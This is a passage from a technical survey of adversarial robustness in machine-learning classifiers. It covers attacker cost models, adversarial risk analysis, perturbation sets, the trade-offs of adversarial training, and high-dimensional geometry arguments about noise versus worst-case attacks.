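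The researchers counted the methods used on those 100 pages. Some pages combined several. The most common methods were changing the style of the company name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company name. A defender could reasonably use these frequencies to decide what to fix first.

The log is weaker evidence about what attackers will never do. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that some pages came from a gradient-based attack, because a finished page rarely shows how it was made. Even if all 100 pages were handmade and were a random sample, up to about 3% of such pages could have been made another way (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The sample also contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A skilled attacker wants the detector to confidently accept a page as harmless, and the analysts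 would never have seen such a page.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect network intrusions, repeats the objection that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It argues that intruders have no access to a deployed model's gradients and that intrusion detection systems are not built for outsiders to query.

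A defender can reply that gradients are only one way to find a harmful perturbation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who repeatedly tries small random changes and keeps the best, which is much the same search without computing a gradient. The paper assumes that such attackers exist and does not document one. But a defender who tests a model with gradients is trying to learn whether a harmful perturbation exists, and that doesn't depend on how real attackers search.

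### What attackers' costs reveal

Defenders can also use costs to help predict an attacker's methods, because attackers prefer cheap ones. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than optimising an adversarial example.

An attacker's effort is hard to measure. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Judged by queries, the first team's attack was the most efficient, but its two members took all 42 days of the contest, partly because they waited to see how others did. The person who needed 608 queries finished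 by day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated the work and may have spent the least effort.

The easiest attack that works also depends on the defence. If the phishing detector learned to cope with blurred and cropped logos, attackers would have a reason to switch to the next easiest method. Estimates of effort are therefore better at predicting attackers' next move than at predicting the distribution of attacks after several rounds of attack and defence.

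### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is a formal way to use such information. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe it as an alternative to game theory. They say game theory tends to give "pessimistic and expensive solutions" because it assumes the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) adds that conventional risk analysis has the opposite weakness, since it cannot represent an intelligent opponent's strategy. Adversarial risk analysis models the opponent's reasoning but lets the defender be unsure about it. When the attacker can see the defence, the analysis proceeds as follows.

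1. List the attacks available, and describe the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs with probability distributions instead of fixed numbers.
2. Draw one value from each distribution, and work out which attack would be best for such an attacker against a particular defence.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which each attack comes out best is its estimated probability against that defence.
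4. Do the same for the other defences, and choose the one with the lowest expected loss.

In the example of the two phishing detectors, suppose a page that gets through earns the attacker 100 units and blurring text is free. Altering the logo costs between 0 and 60 units a page, because victims trust an unfamiliar logo less, and the firm considers every value in that range equally likely.

Against the logo detector, blurring earns the attacker an average of 10 units a page, and altering the logo earns 50 minus its cost. The attacker alters the logo whenever that costs less than 40, which happens in two draws out of three, so the detector misses ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 10% = 36.7% of pages. Against the text detector, blurring earns 40 and altering the logo earns at most 20, so the attacker always blurs and the detector misses 40%. The logo detector is therefore the better choice under this analysis,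 although the text detector was better under Wald's rule.

The result is sensitive to the guess about costs. If the upper limit is 45 units instead of 60, the attacker alters the logo in eight draws out of nine, the logo detector misses 45.6%, and the text detector is the better choice. This method accounts for attackers adapting, because it estimates a separate set of probabilities for each defence. It requires a fair idea of what attackers want and what resources they have.

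The analysis is harder when the attacker can't see the defence, because the defender must then guess what the attacker believes about the defender, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using an uninformative distribution there. Banks and colleagues admit that every version of the method takes significant effort.

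Ríos Insua and colleagues also object that game theory usually assumes each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which is doubtful in security, where attackers hide them. This objection is strong against using game theory to predict an attacker's behaviour, but much weaker against a worst-case guarantee, which treats the attacker's gain as the defender's loss. If the attacker wants something else, the defender's loss can be lower than the guarantee but never higher. So the worst case requires no knowledge of the attacker's aims, but it may lead the defender to prepare for an attack that no attacker wants to make.

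### Perturbations that don't adapt

Sensor noise, vibration and weather do not change in response to a defence. Their frequencies can drift, as when a camera ages, but not towards a model's weaknesses. The second premise of the argument for the worst case therefore fails here, and a measured distribution is better evidence. A defender who ignores it may give up accuracy to prevent extremely rare failures.

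The same is true of attackers who only add random noise, but a defender can rarely rule out more skilled ones, and even a few of those make a large difference. *PRBench* (Zhang et al.) reports that, for one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, uniform noise with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 turns a correct answer into a wrong one 2.36% of the time, whereas AutoAttack succeeds on every image. If 2.3% of attackers ran AutoAttack and the rest added noise, the AutoAttack users would cause about half of the failures.

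### The choice of perturbation set

The worst-case limit covers only perturbations inside Δ. If an attacker uses a perturbation from outside the set with probability η, and the model's worst-case failure rate inside it is w, then

failure rate ≤ η + (1 − η)w

With w = 25% and η = 10%, the limit is 32.5%. The defender no longer needs to know how often each perturbation occurs but must still know something about η, so some of the uncertainty is now about the set instead of the distribution.

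Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on defences has chosen an unrealistic set. More than fifty papers gave the attacker a randomly chosen input and allowed only a small change to it, as measured by a norm. They propose describing attackers by what they must preserve, and distinguish five cases:

- **Indistinguishable change.** A person must not be able to tell the altered input from the original.
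- **Content-preserving change.** Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop or re-film the picture, as long as people can still watch the fight.
- **Non-suspicious input.** A banned person trying to pass a face-recognition camera can wear any disguise that doesn't alert the guards.
- **Content-constrained input.** A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement.
- **Unconstrained input.** A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

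Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real example of the first case, in which the attacker's changes must be undetectable. This case is the closest to the standard norm ball. Attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, but they seldom need to be undetectable. Even when they do, a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. For example, shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

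The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is the stop sign. Researchers had often justified their work with an attacker who makes tiny changes to a sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can blow a sign down.

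An attacker may not need the model to make a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that shrinks an image before it reaches the model. The model correctly labels the small image, but that image shows something different from the original.

There are two good replies for worst-case analysis. First, a distribution has the same problem, because it also rules out some perturbations by giving them zero probability. Choosing a distribution means deciding which perturbations can happen, as choosing a set does, and also how often each one happens. Second, a defender can often derive the set from the attacker's purpose. In the cases above, the spam has to deliver its advertisement and the fight has to be watchable.

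Neither reply shows that the norm ball describes real attackers. The defender also can't solve the problem by making the set of allowed changes as large as possible, because an attacker who can replace the whole image will always win. Gilmer and colleagues recommend sets for which no practical attack or defence succeeds every time. Choosing such a set requires knowledge of the application, and choosing badly is a major source of false confidence.

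### Is preparing for the worst too conservative?

Training a model for the worst case, unlike testing it, changes the model and has measurable drawbacks. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. The table shows three versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise column is for uniform noise of radius 0.03 and counts only images that the network labelled correctly before the noise was added, while the AutoAttack column counts all test images.

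| Training method | Clean accuracy | Still correct under noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% | 3 |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | about 0% | 3 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% | 30 |

Adversarial training gives the best result under noise, even without training on random noise. Training on noise gives almost no protection from attack. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns across their datasets and conclude that robustness to noise generally comes "for free" with adversarial training. They tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for separate noise-robustness methods.

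"For free" is misleading because the noise column leaves out the images that each network misclassifies before any noise is added. Zhang and colleagues exclude them because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. But excluding these images gives a higher score than counting them as failures would, which favors the adversarially trained network because it misclassifies about three times as many clean images as the ordinary one. Multiplying clean accuracy by the noise figure gives the share of all test images that a network labels correctly both before and after the noise.

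| Training method | Noise radius 0.03 | Noise radius 0.08 | Noise radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

At a radius of 0.03, adversarial training is about nine percentage points worse than ordinary training. It beats training on uniform noise only at the largest radius, where it equals training on Gaussian noise. Adversarial training is therefore too cautious for a system that faces only mild noise.

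Where attacks are possible, whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how common they are and how much harm they do. Suppose a share s of inputs are attacks as strong as AutoAttack, and the rest are clean. Ordinary training then gives an accuracy of 94.85% × (1 − s), and adversarial training gives 83.83% × (1 − s) + 46.34% × s. The two are equal at s = 19%, so if every mistake does the same harm, adversarial training is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than that share of inputs.

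Few systems face that many attacks, but mistakes that attackers cause are often worse than ordinary ones. If one does 100 times as much harm, the break-even share falls to 0.24%, or about one input in 420. The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training also depends on the method. A variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced, which uses a different loss function to generate the attacks, reached 87.55% on clean images and 44.77% under AutoAttack, so the drop was about 7 points instead of 11.

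These calculations treat the model as the whole defence. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook blocks spam with four layers, which look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. Attackers have to get past every layer, and those who fail usually can't tell which one stopped them. The worst-case failure rate of the content classifier can therefore be much higher than that of the whole system.

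*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) tries to make adversarial training less extreme by generating training examples with both gradient steps and random noise, then giving less weight to those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the resulting network stayed correct 80.62% of the time under random noise at a scale of 0.2, compared with 77.03% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy was about the same, at 82.44% and 82.00%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 45.80% to 32.53%.

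Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute the improvement under noise to the lower weight on extreme examples. In their own test, however, the CIFAR-10 network kept most of the gain without the weights, reaching 79.81%, which suggests that the weights played a smaller role there. On a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, the weights accounted for about 3 of the 8 points gained. The CIFAR-10 network gained less than 4 points of accuracy under noise but lost 13 under PGD, while the CIFAR-100 network gained 8 and lost about 7. Giving up this protection from attack may be sensible for a system that faces strong noise and no skilled attackers, but it is risky when the attackers are unknown.

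### Matching the analysis to the source

In discussing the order of play, Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the process that produces the perturbations depends on the model. The defender can measure that process if it doesn't depend on the model, but otherwise any measurement may be out of date as soon as the defence changes.

| Source of perturbations | Depends on the model? | Suitable analysis |
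|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise with plenty of measurements | No | Failure rate under the measured distribution |
| Weather or new equipment with few measurements | No | Lowest robustness over a family of plausible distributions |
| Attackers who use simple, fixed methods | Not yet | Failure rate on logged attacks, with a worst-case test in case they change methods |
| Attackers whose aims and costs the defender can estimate | Yes | Adversarial risk analysis under several different estimates, alongside the worst case |
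| Attackers about whom the defender knows little | Yes | Worst case over every change that would still serve an attacker's purpose |

Many systems face more than one of these sources. A car's camera has to cope with rain and possibly with someone who puts stickers on signs. The defender should report a separate figure for each, because a single average would depend on how often people tamper with signs, which nobody knows.

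## Why random noise misses what an attacker finds in many dimensions

In the comparison above, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network stayed correct under almost 98% of random perturbations, yet AutoAttack made it fail on every image. Much of that gap comes from the number of input dimensions. The gap also appears in a linear classifier, which is simple enough to analyze exactly, and the same calculation applies surprisingly well to neural networks.

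### Noise against a flat boundary

A linear classifier with two labels computes a weighted sum of the input values, w·x + b, and picks the label from the sign, so the decision boundary is flat. Let r be the ℓ2 distance from the input x to the boundary, and let u be the unit vector that points from x straight to the boundary. An attacker who knows w moves the input along u and crosses the boundary after a distance r. For any other perturbation δ, only the part along u brings the input closer to the boundary, so the classifier fails when u·δ reaches r.

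Suppose v is a random direction of length 1. The squares of its d components add up to 1 and every direction is equally likely, so its component along u has a mean square of 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d. A perturbation along v therefore needs a length of order r√d to reach the boundary. The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for an ImageNet one.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every input value. The total length of the noise is close to σ√d, but its component along u has standard deviation σ whatever d is. The failure rate is therefore

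P = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the noise is ten times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, so that σ√d = 10r. On CIFAR-10, r/σ is then 55.4/10, or about 5.5, and the classifier fails about 1.5 times in 100 million. The table gives the failure rate for other lengths.

| Length of the noise | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
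| 10r | 1.5 in 100 million | about 10⁻³²⁹ |
| 20r | 0.28% | about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁴ |
| 50r | 13% | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100r | 29% | 0.005% |

An ℓ∞ budget of ε produces a similar gap. Suppose every weight has the same size c. An attacker who moves each input value by ε in the harmful direction changes the weighted sum by εcd. Uniform noise moves some values in the harmful direction and others in the opposite direction, so most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by only εc√(d/3). For CIFAR-10, the attacker's change is √(3d) = 96 times as large.

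*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching limit for noise spread uniformly over a ball of radius kr. Such noise causes failure with probability at most ½(1 − 1/k²)^(d/2), which is about one in ten million for k = 10 and d = 3,072. The paper also constructs a case where the gap disappears. If the typical distance r shrinks towards zero as d grows, noise of a fixed length can keep a constant chance of crossing the boundary. In the Gaussian formula, this happens when r shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because r/σ then stays the same. So the gap depends on the classifier keeping typical inputs some distance from its boundary, as any usable classifier should.

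To compare real networks with this theory, they took each image they could attack and drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the smallest adversarial one they had found. On ImageNet, at least one of the 2,000 changed the answer for 2.5% of images with one standard network and 1.4% with another. On CIFAR-10, the figure was about 41% for networks that only had to tell two classes apart. The linear formula predicts about 0.003% for CIFAR-10 and practically zero for ImageNet.

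The excess on CIFAR-10 could arise because the attack missed the shortest perturbation. If the true minimum were half the length of the perturbation found, the noise would be 20 times as long as r instead of 10 times, and 2,000 draws would almost always include a failure. On ImageNet, the perturbation found would have to be about 14 times as long as the true minimum to have the same effect, so curved boundaries are a more likely explanation there. The linear formula therefore predicts the direction of the gap and its growth with d well, but it gives poor estimates of a real network's failure rate under large noise.

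### An attacker who controls part of the input

Many attackers can change only part of an input, such as the readings from one sensor among several. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study a simplified version of this case. They pick m directions at random, and the attacker can move only in combinations of them. When m = 1, the attacker is limited to a single random direction, and when m equals the input's dimension d, the attacker can move in any direction.

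For a linear classifier, the earlier argument needs only a small change. The part of u that lies within the attacker's m dimensions has a squared length of about m/d, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length

r√(d/m)

An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions, or about 31 of them on CIFAR-10, while the other 99% are random therefore needs a perturbation ten times as long as the minimum. Random noise of the same length would succeed about 1.5 times in 100 million, whereas this attacker succeeds nearly every time with a slightly longer perturbation.

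Fawzi and colleagues also bound the error in this formula. With two classes and m of at least 250, the attacker's minimum length is between about 0.89 and 1.14 times r√(d/m), with probability at least 70%. The range is much wider for a single random direction, which can run almost parallel to the boundary.

A neural network's boundary bends, and for such models the proof requires that it not bend too sharply. Take a point on the boundary between two classes and find the largest ball that touches it from one side without crossing to the other. Do the same from the other side and keep the smaller radius. Let R be the smallest radius that this procedure gives anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has an infinite R. The condition is

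R ≥ 5ζ(d/m)r

where ζ is close to 1 for large m and rises steeply for small m. With 1% of the dimensions, R must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. If every nearby class meets this condition, the minimum length stays within a constant factor of r√(d/m). The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, so sharp corners where three regions meet don't violate it.

R is very hard to measure for a real network, so Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of several networks. The boundaries looked almost flat except at the corners. Fawzi and colleagues then tested the formula itself on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m from d down to d/100. The average perturbation was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. They did not test smaller fractions of d in this way, so the result is weaker evidence about single random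 directions, for which the curvature condition is also strictest.

In a further demonstration, the attacker could add only the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a photograph, in many positions and sizes and at any strength. The number of dimensions was 228 times the number of such patterns, so the formula predicts a perturbation about 15 times the minimum length. The attack changed the network's answer, but the photograph still looked the same.

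Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended this work from the length of the smallest perturbation to the success rate of PGD, and from the ℓ2 norm to other norms. The ℓp norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p goes to infinity. They found that for a given model the success rate depends almost entirely on one number:

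ε(m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

At p = 2, q is also 2, and the formula agrees with Fawzi and colleagues'. For an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1, so an attacker who controls 1% of the values needs 100 times the budget, compared with 10 times for an ℓ2 budget. This is because, in a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ limit, each value contributes separately, so 1% of the values contribute about 1% of the total effect, whereas under an ℓ2 limit, an attacker with fewer values to change can change each of them more.

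The formula fitted networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It worked less well at p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of the sizes of the changes. Against a linear classifier, an attacker with that budget does best by changing only the input value with the largest weight, so the attack's success depends on which values the attacker controls as well as how many.

Godfrey and colleagues report that success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. Their formula implies that this threshold depends on the budget. An ℓ∞ attacker with ten times the budget needed to succeed using every dimension can still succeed using only 10% of them, but an attacker with just enough budget needs them all. Against an adversarially trained model, success would probably start to fall at a much higher percentage.

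These are also averages over random choices of dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues warn that attackers who choose their dimensions carefully can probably do better. In the extreme case, a linear classifier, the direction u alone is enough. A defender who protects 90% of the input should therefore find out which 10% remains exposed before relying on the average.

### What failures under noise reveal

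Failures under noise can also show that adversarial examples are nearby. For a linear classifier, solving P = Φ(−r/σ) for the distance gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and is negative for P below ½. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%. The nearest error is then 0.23 from the clean image in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a typical noisy input is 0.17 away, so the error is further off than the noise usually reaches. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a typical noisy image is 5.54 away, and the error is 24 times closer.

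A related result holds for every model, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. If a model gets a share P of the noisy copies of an image wrong, with P below ½, the median distance from a copy to the nearest input the model gets wrong is at most −σΦ⁻¹(P). For P = 1%, this is 2.33σ, whatever the dimension d. The bound follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and a flat boundary reaches it exactly.

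The first result gives the distance from the clean image to an error, but it needs a linear model. The second applies to all models but measures the distance from noisy copies of the image, and the clean image could be further from an error than those copies are.

The second result means that some robustness goals require very low failure rates under noise. Suppose a defender wants the median noisy CIFAR-10 image, at σ = 0.1, to be at least 0.5 (the standard ℓ2 budget) from the nearest error. That distance is 5σ, so the failure rate under the noise can be no higher than about 3 in 10 million. Achieving that rate would not prove that errors are at least 0.5 away, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance.

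To test how closely real networks match the linear case, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% failure rate, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. For most images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed most from this prediction, with errors farther from the clean image. Ordinary adversarial examples are about as close as the failure rate under noise would suggest, so Ford and colleagues conclude that explaining their closeness doesn't require assuming a strangely shaped boundary.

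One of their ImageNet examples also shows the risk of relying on the flat-boundary estimate for a single image. Noise with σ = 0.08 made a network label a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of draws. If the boundary were flat, the nearest image labeled "miniature poodle" would be 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at 0.024, about ten times closer than the estimate.

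### From random directions to adversarial ones

If adversarial perturbations differ this much from random noise, an attack's success may not indicate how well a model performs under noise. Rossolini (2026) tested this in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* by gradually varying perturbations between random noise and adversarial attacks.

1. Attack an image, and let v be the direction of the resulting perturbation, with length 1.
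2. Draw d independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, and add κ times v.
3. Adjust the result to the same size as the original perturbation, add it to the image, and check whether the model fails.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a total of 256 draws to estimate the failure rate.

At κ = 0 the direction is completely random, and as κ grows it approaches the attacker's. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The third attack, Rossolini's own, averages the gradient over noisy points around its current direction, so it favours broad regions of failure over narrow ones.

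| Attack | Success rate | Failure rate at κ ≈ 20 | κ needed for a 25% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Rossolini's attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

PGD has the highest success rate, but the perturbations it finds are the most fragile. Mixing in moderate noise makes nearly all of them stop working. The one-step fast gradient sign method succeeds less often but tends to find directions with more failures around them. A defender should still use the strongest attack to measure the worst case, but that attack's success rate is little guide to how the model handles noise.

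Rossolini's proposed reference point, κ = d^(1/4), or about 20 for ImageNet, is further from uniform noise than Rossolini suggests in describing it as reasonably close. At κ = 20, the component along v is about 5% of the perturbation's length. For a random direction in 150,528 dimensions, that component has a standard deviation of 0.26%, so 5% is about 20 standard deviations out and has a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁶. The failure rates in the third column are useful for comparing attacks, but they aren't estimates of the risk from random noise.

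In the same paper, the images vulnerable at κ = 2 were largely the same ones vulnerable to uniform noise, but by κ = 10 the match was much weaker. At κ = 5, the vulnerable images were mostly those that the network had classified with low confidence. Rossolini also tried up to 700,000 uniform perturbations on each image and counted the image as a failure if any of them worked. Even then, noise produced a much lower failure rate than the attacks did, except at large budgets.

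### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

The calculations so far assume a boundary near the input and compare ways of reaching it, but they don't explain why the boundary is near. One proposed explanation is concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all the volume is close to any region that fills at least half the space.

The simplest example is a sphere of radius 1. In three dimensions, 3.5% of its surface is within 0.035 of the plane through the equator, but in 3,072 dimensions, about 95% is. So if a classifier gives one label to the northern half and another to the southern half, nearly every point in 3,072 dimensions is close to a point with the other label. Dividing the surface into equal halves of a different shape doesn't help, because a half-sphere already leaves the points outside it as far away as possible.

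Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, applied this idea to an artificial task. The inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the model has to identify which sphere each point is on. They prove that if a model mislabels a share P of the inner sphere, with P at most ½, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

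−Φ⁻¹(P)/√d

If a model has a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the average point is within about 0.10 of an error. Doubling that limit requires an error rate below 2 in a million. This holds for any kind of model and any arrangement of its errors.

They then trained a neural network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. PGD still found errors when they restricted it to points on the correct sphere. On the inner sphere, these errors were an average of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they trained networks in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though some may have existed.

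The theorem does not apply to a model with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. They used a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. The model is perfect only if all 500 of its coefficients lie in a certain range. When they trained it on a constant supply of new points, every coefficient fell in that range and the model had no adversarial examples. They also trained it on a fixed set of one million points. Most of the coefficients were then wrong and adversarial examples existed, but the model still passed 20 million random tests, so random testing could not distinguish it from the perfect one.

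Shafahi and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2018 that applies even to perfect classifiers, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain. Every input value lies between 0 and 1, so the input space is a cube with d dimensions. Consider a class to which the model assigns less than half of the cube's volume. An input from that class is either already misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

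1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

Here U is the highest probability density of the class, which is 1 if the class is spread uniformly over the cube. If U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. A distance of 1 is short in the CIFAR-10 cube, where two random points are typically about 23 apart.

The number of dimensions, d, affects this formula only through any effect it has on U. It still matters because a perturbation of the same total length becomes harder to see as d grows. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly, changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4.6 of the 255 colour levels, and each value of an ImageNet image by less than one level.

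### Images fill very little of the cube

The theorem is uninformative when U is large enough that the formula gives a probability below zero. This can happen when a class fills only a tiny part of the cube, because its density there must be very high.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that any robust classifier depends on this kind of localisation. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier withstands every ℓ2 perturbation of size ε on all but a small share of inputs, then at least one class must have nearly all its probability inside a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−dε). For ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, that factor is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

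Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Two classes could occupy the same small set and be impossible to tell apart, so the classes must also be separate. A robust classifier exists if each class lies in its own set and the sets barely overlap the other classes, even when expanded by 2ε in every direction. This classifier gives each label to every point within ε of the corresponding set.

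One of their examples is on a sphere, where the concentration argument looked strongest. The first class lies within 0.1 of the north pole, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere and, in high dimensions, is almost all near the equator. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates them. With ε = 0.01, an attacker can push only about a tenth of the first class across the cut, and hardly any of the second. The density of the first class is unbounded at the pole, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information about this case.

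Pal and colleagues cite human vision as a reason to think that photographs allow robust classification. Their proof shows only that a robust classifier exists when the conditions hold. It doesn't give a general way to train one, and other researchers have shown that finding one can be computationally hard.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real images are localised. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures that a model must match to the program that made them (ResynthDB). For each class, they generated altered copies until they had at least 30,000 images, then estimated the volume of a box around them all. They wrote this volume as e^(−λd). The share of the cube that a class fills would shrink exponentially with d even if λ stayed constant, but λ also rose, from an average of 0.80 for VegSeed at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91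 at 96 by 96.

With that volume, U is at least e^(λd), and the formula gives a probability above zero only when the mean squared change per value is around λ/π or more. For VegSeed, this means changing every value by about half the range from black to white at 32 by 32 pixels, and by about 96% of the range at 96 by 96 pixels. Successful attacks in the study typically needed between 0.1% and 1%. The theorem is correct but gives no information about perturbations of that size on these images.

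This removes one argument that adversarial examples are inevitable, but it doesn't show that robust classifiers exist for these images. A robust classifier requires localisation, but the classes must also be far enough apart, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had no practical way to check that.

### The same images at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran experiments because the theory was inconclusive. Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet would mix the effect of dimension with the effect of different pictures, so they shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. At each resolution they trained four kinds of network, once without a defence and once with each of three defences: adversarial training, image compression and noise removal. This made 192 networks across the three datasets.

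They attacked each network with a version of PGD tuned to find small perturbations. For each image, they recorded the mean squared change per input value, then took the level enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this level for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The last two columns convert it to ℓ2 length, which is √(d × mean squared change).

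| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | ℓ2 length, 64 pixels | ℓ2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

By the first measure, attacks become much easier as resolution rises. On VegSeed, the attacker had to change a typical value by 6.6 colour levels at 64 pixels but only 1.7 levels at 400. Targeted attacks also became easier, even with the hardest target label, and the extra distortion needed to force a particular label shrank as the images grew.

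By the second measure, total length, attacks on the most robust networks become harder as images get larger. A 400-pixel image has 480,000 values, 39 times as many as the 12,288 in a 64-pixel one, so the length rises unless the mean squared change falls by a factor of more than 39. For VegSeed, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 15, so the length rose. This comparison is partly between different networks, because the most robust one was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet50 at 400. For the adversarially trained ResNet50 alone, the length rose even more, from 1.7 to 4.6.

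The better measure depends on the threat model. If the attacker must avoid visible changes, the change per value is more relevant, and higher resolution helps the attacker. If the budget is a fixed ℓ2 length, higher resolution helps the defender in these three comparisons. Some other networks got weaker by both measures. On ResynthDB, the length needed to fool the adversarially trained ResNet50 fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Identifying which program made an image probably depends on faint, fine-grained traces, which a small perturbation can disturb.

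Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the way neural networks are built. A simple alternative classifier suggests that high dimension alone can't be responsible. It would shrink each 400-pixel image to 64 pixels by averaging neighbouring values, then apply the robust 64-pixel network. To change an average, the attacker has to shift the whole group of values behind it, so the mean squared change needed on VegSeed would stay near 6.67 × 10⁻⁴, and the total length of the change would grow from 2.9 to about 18. Fooling the best network trained directly on 400-pixel images took a change of only 4.6. Shrinking the images discards detail, though, and the low-resolution networks were usually less accurate on clean images.

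## What it costs to rule out every harmful perturbation

To prove that an image has no adversarial example, a defender has to account for every perturbation in the allowed set, and there are too many to try one by one. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 settings (the original level and 8 on either side), so the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image allow up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, perturbed versions. Even with only three settings for each value (8 levels down, no change, 8 levels up), there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. A computer that had checked a trillion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁹ by now.

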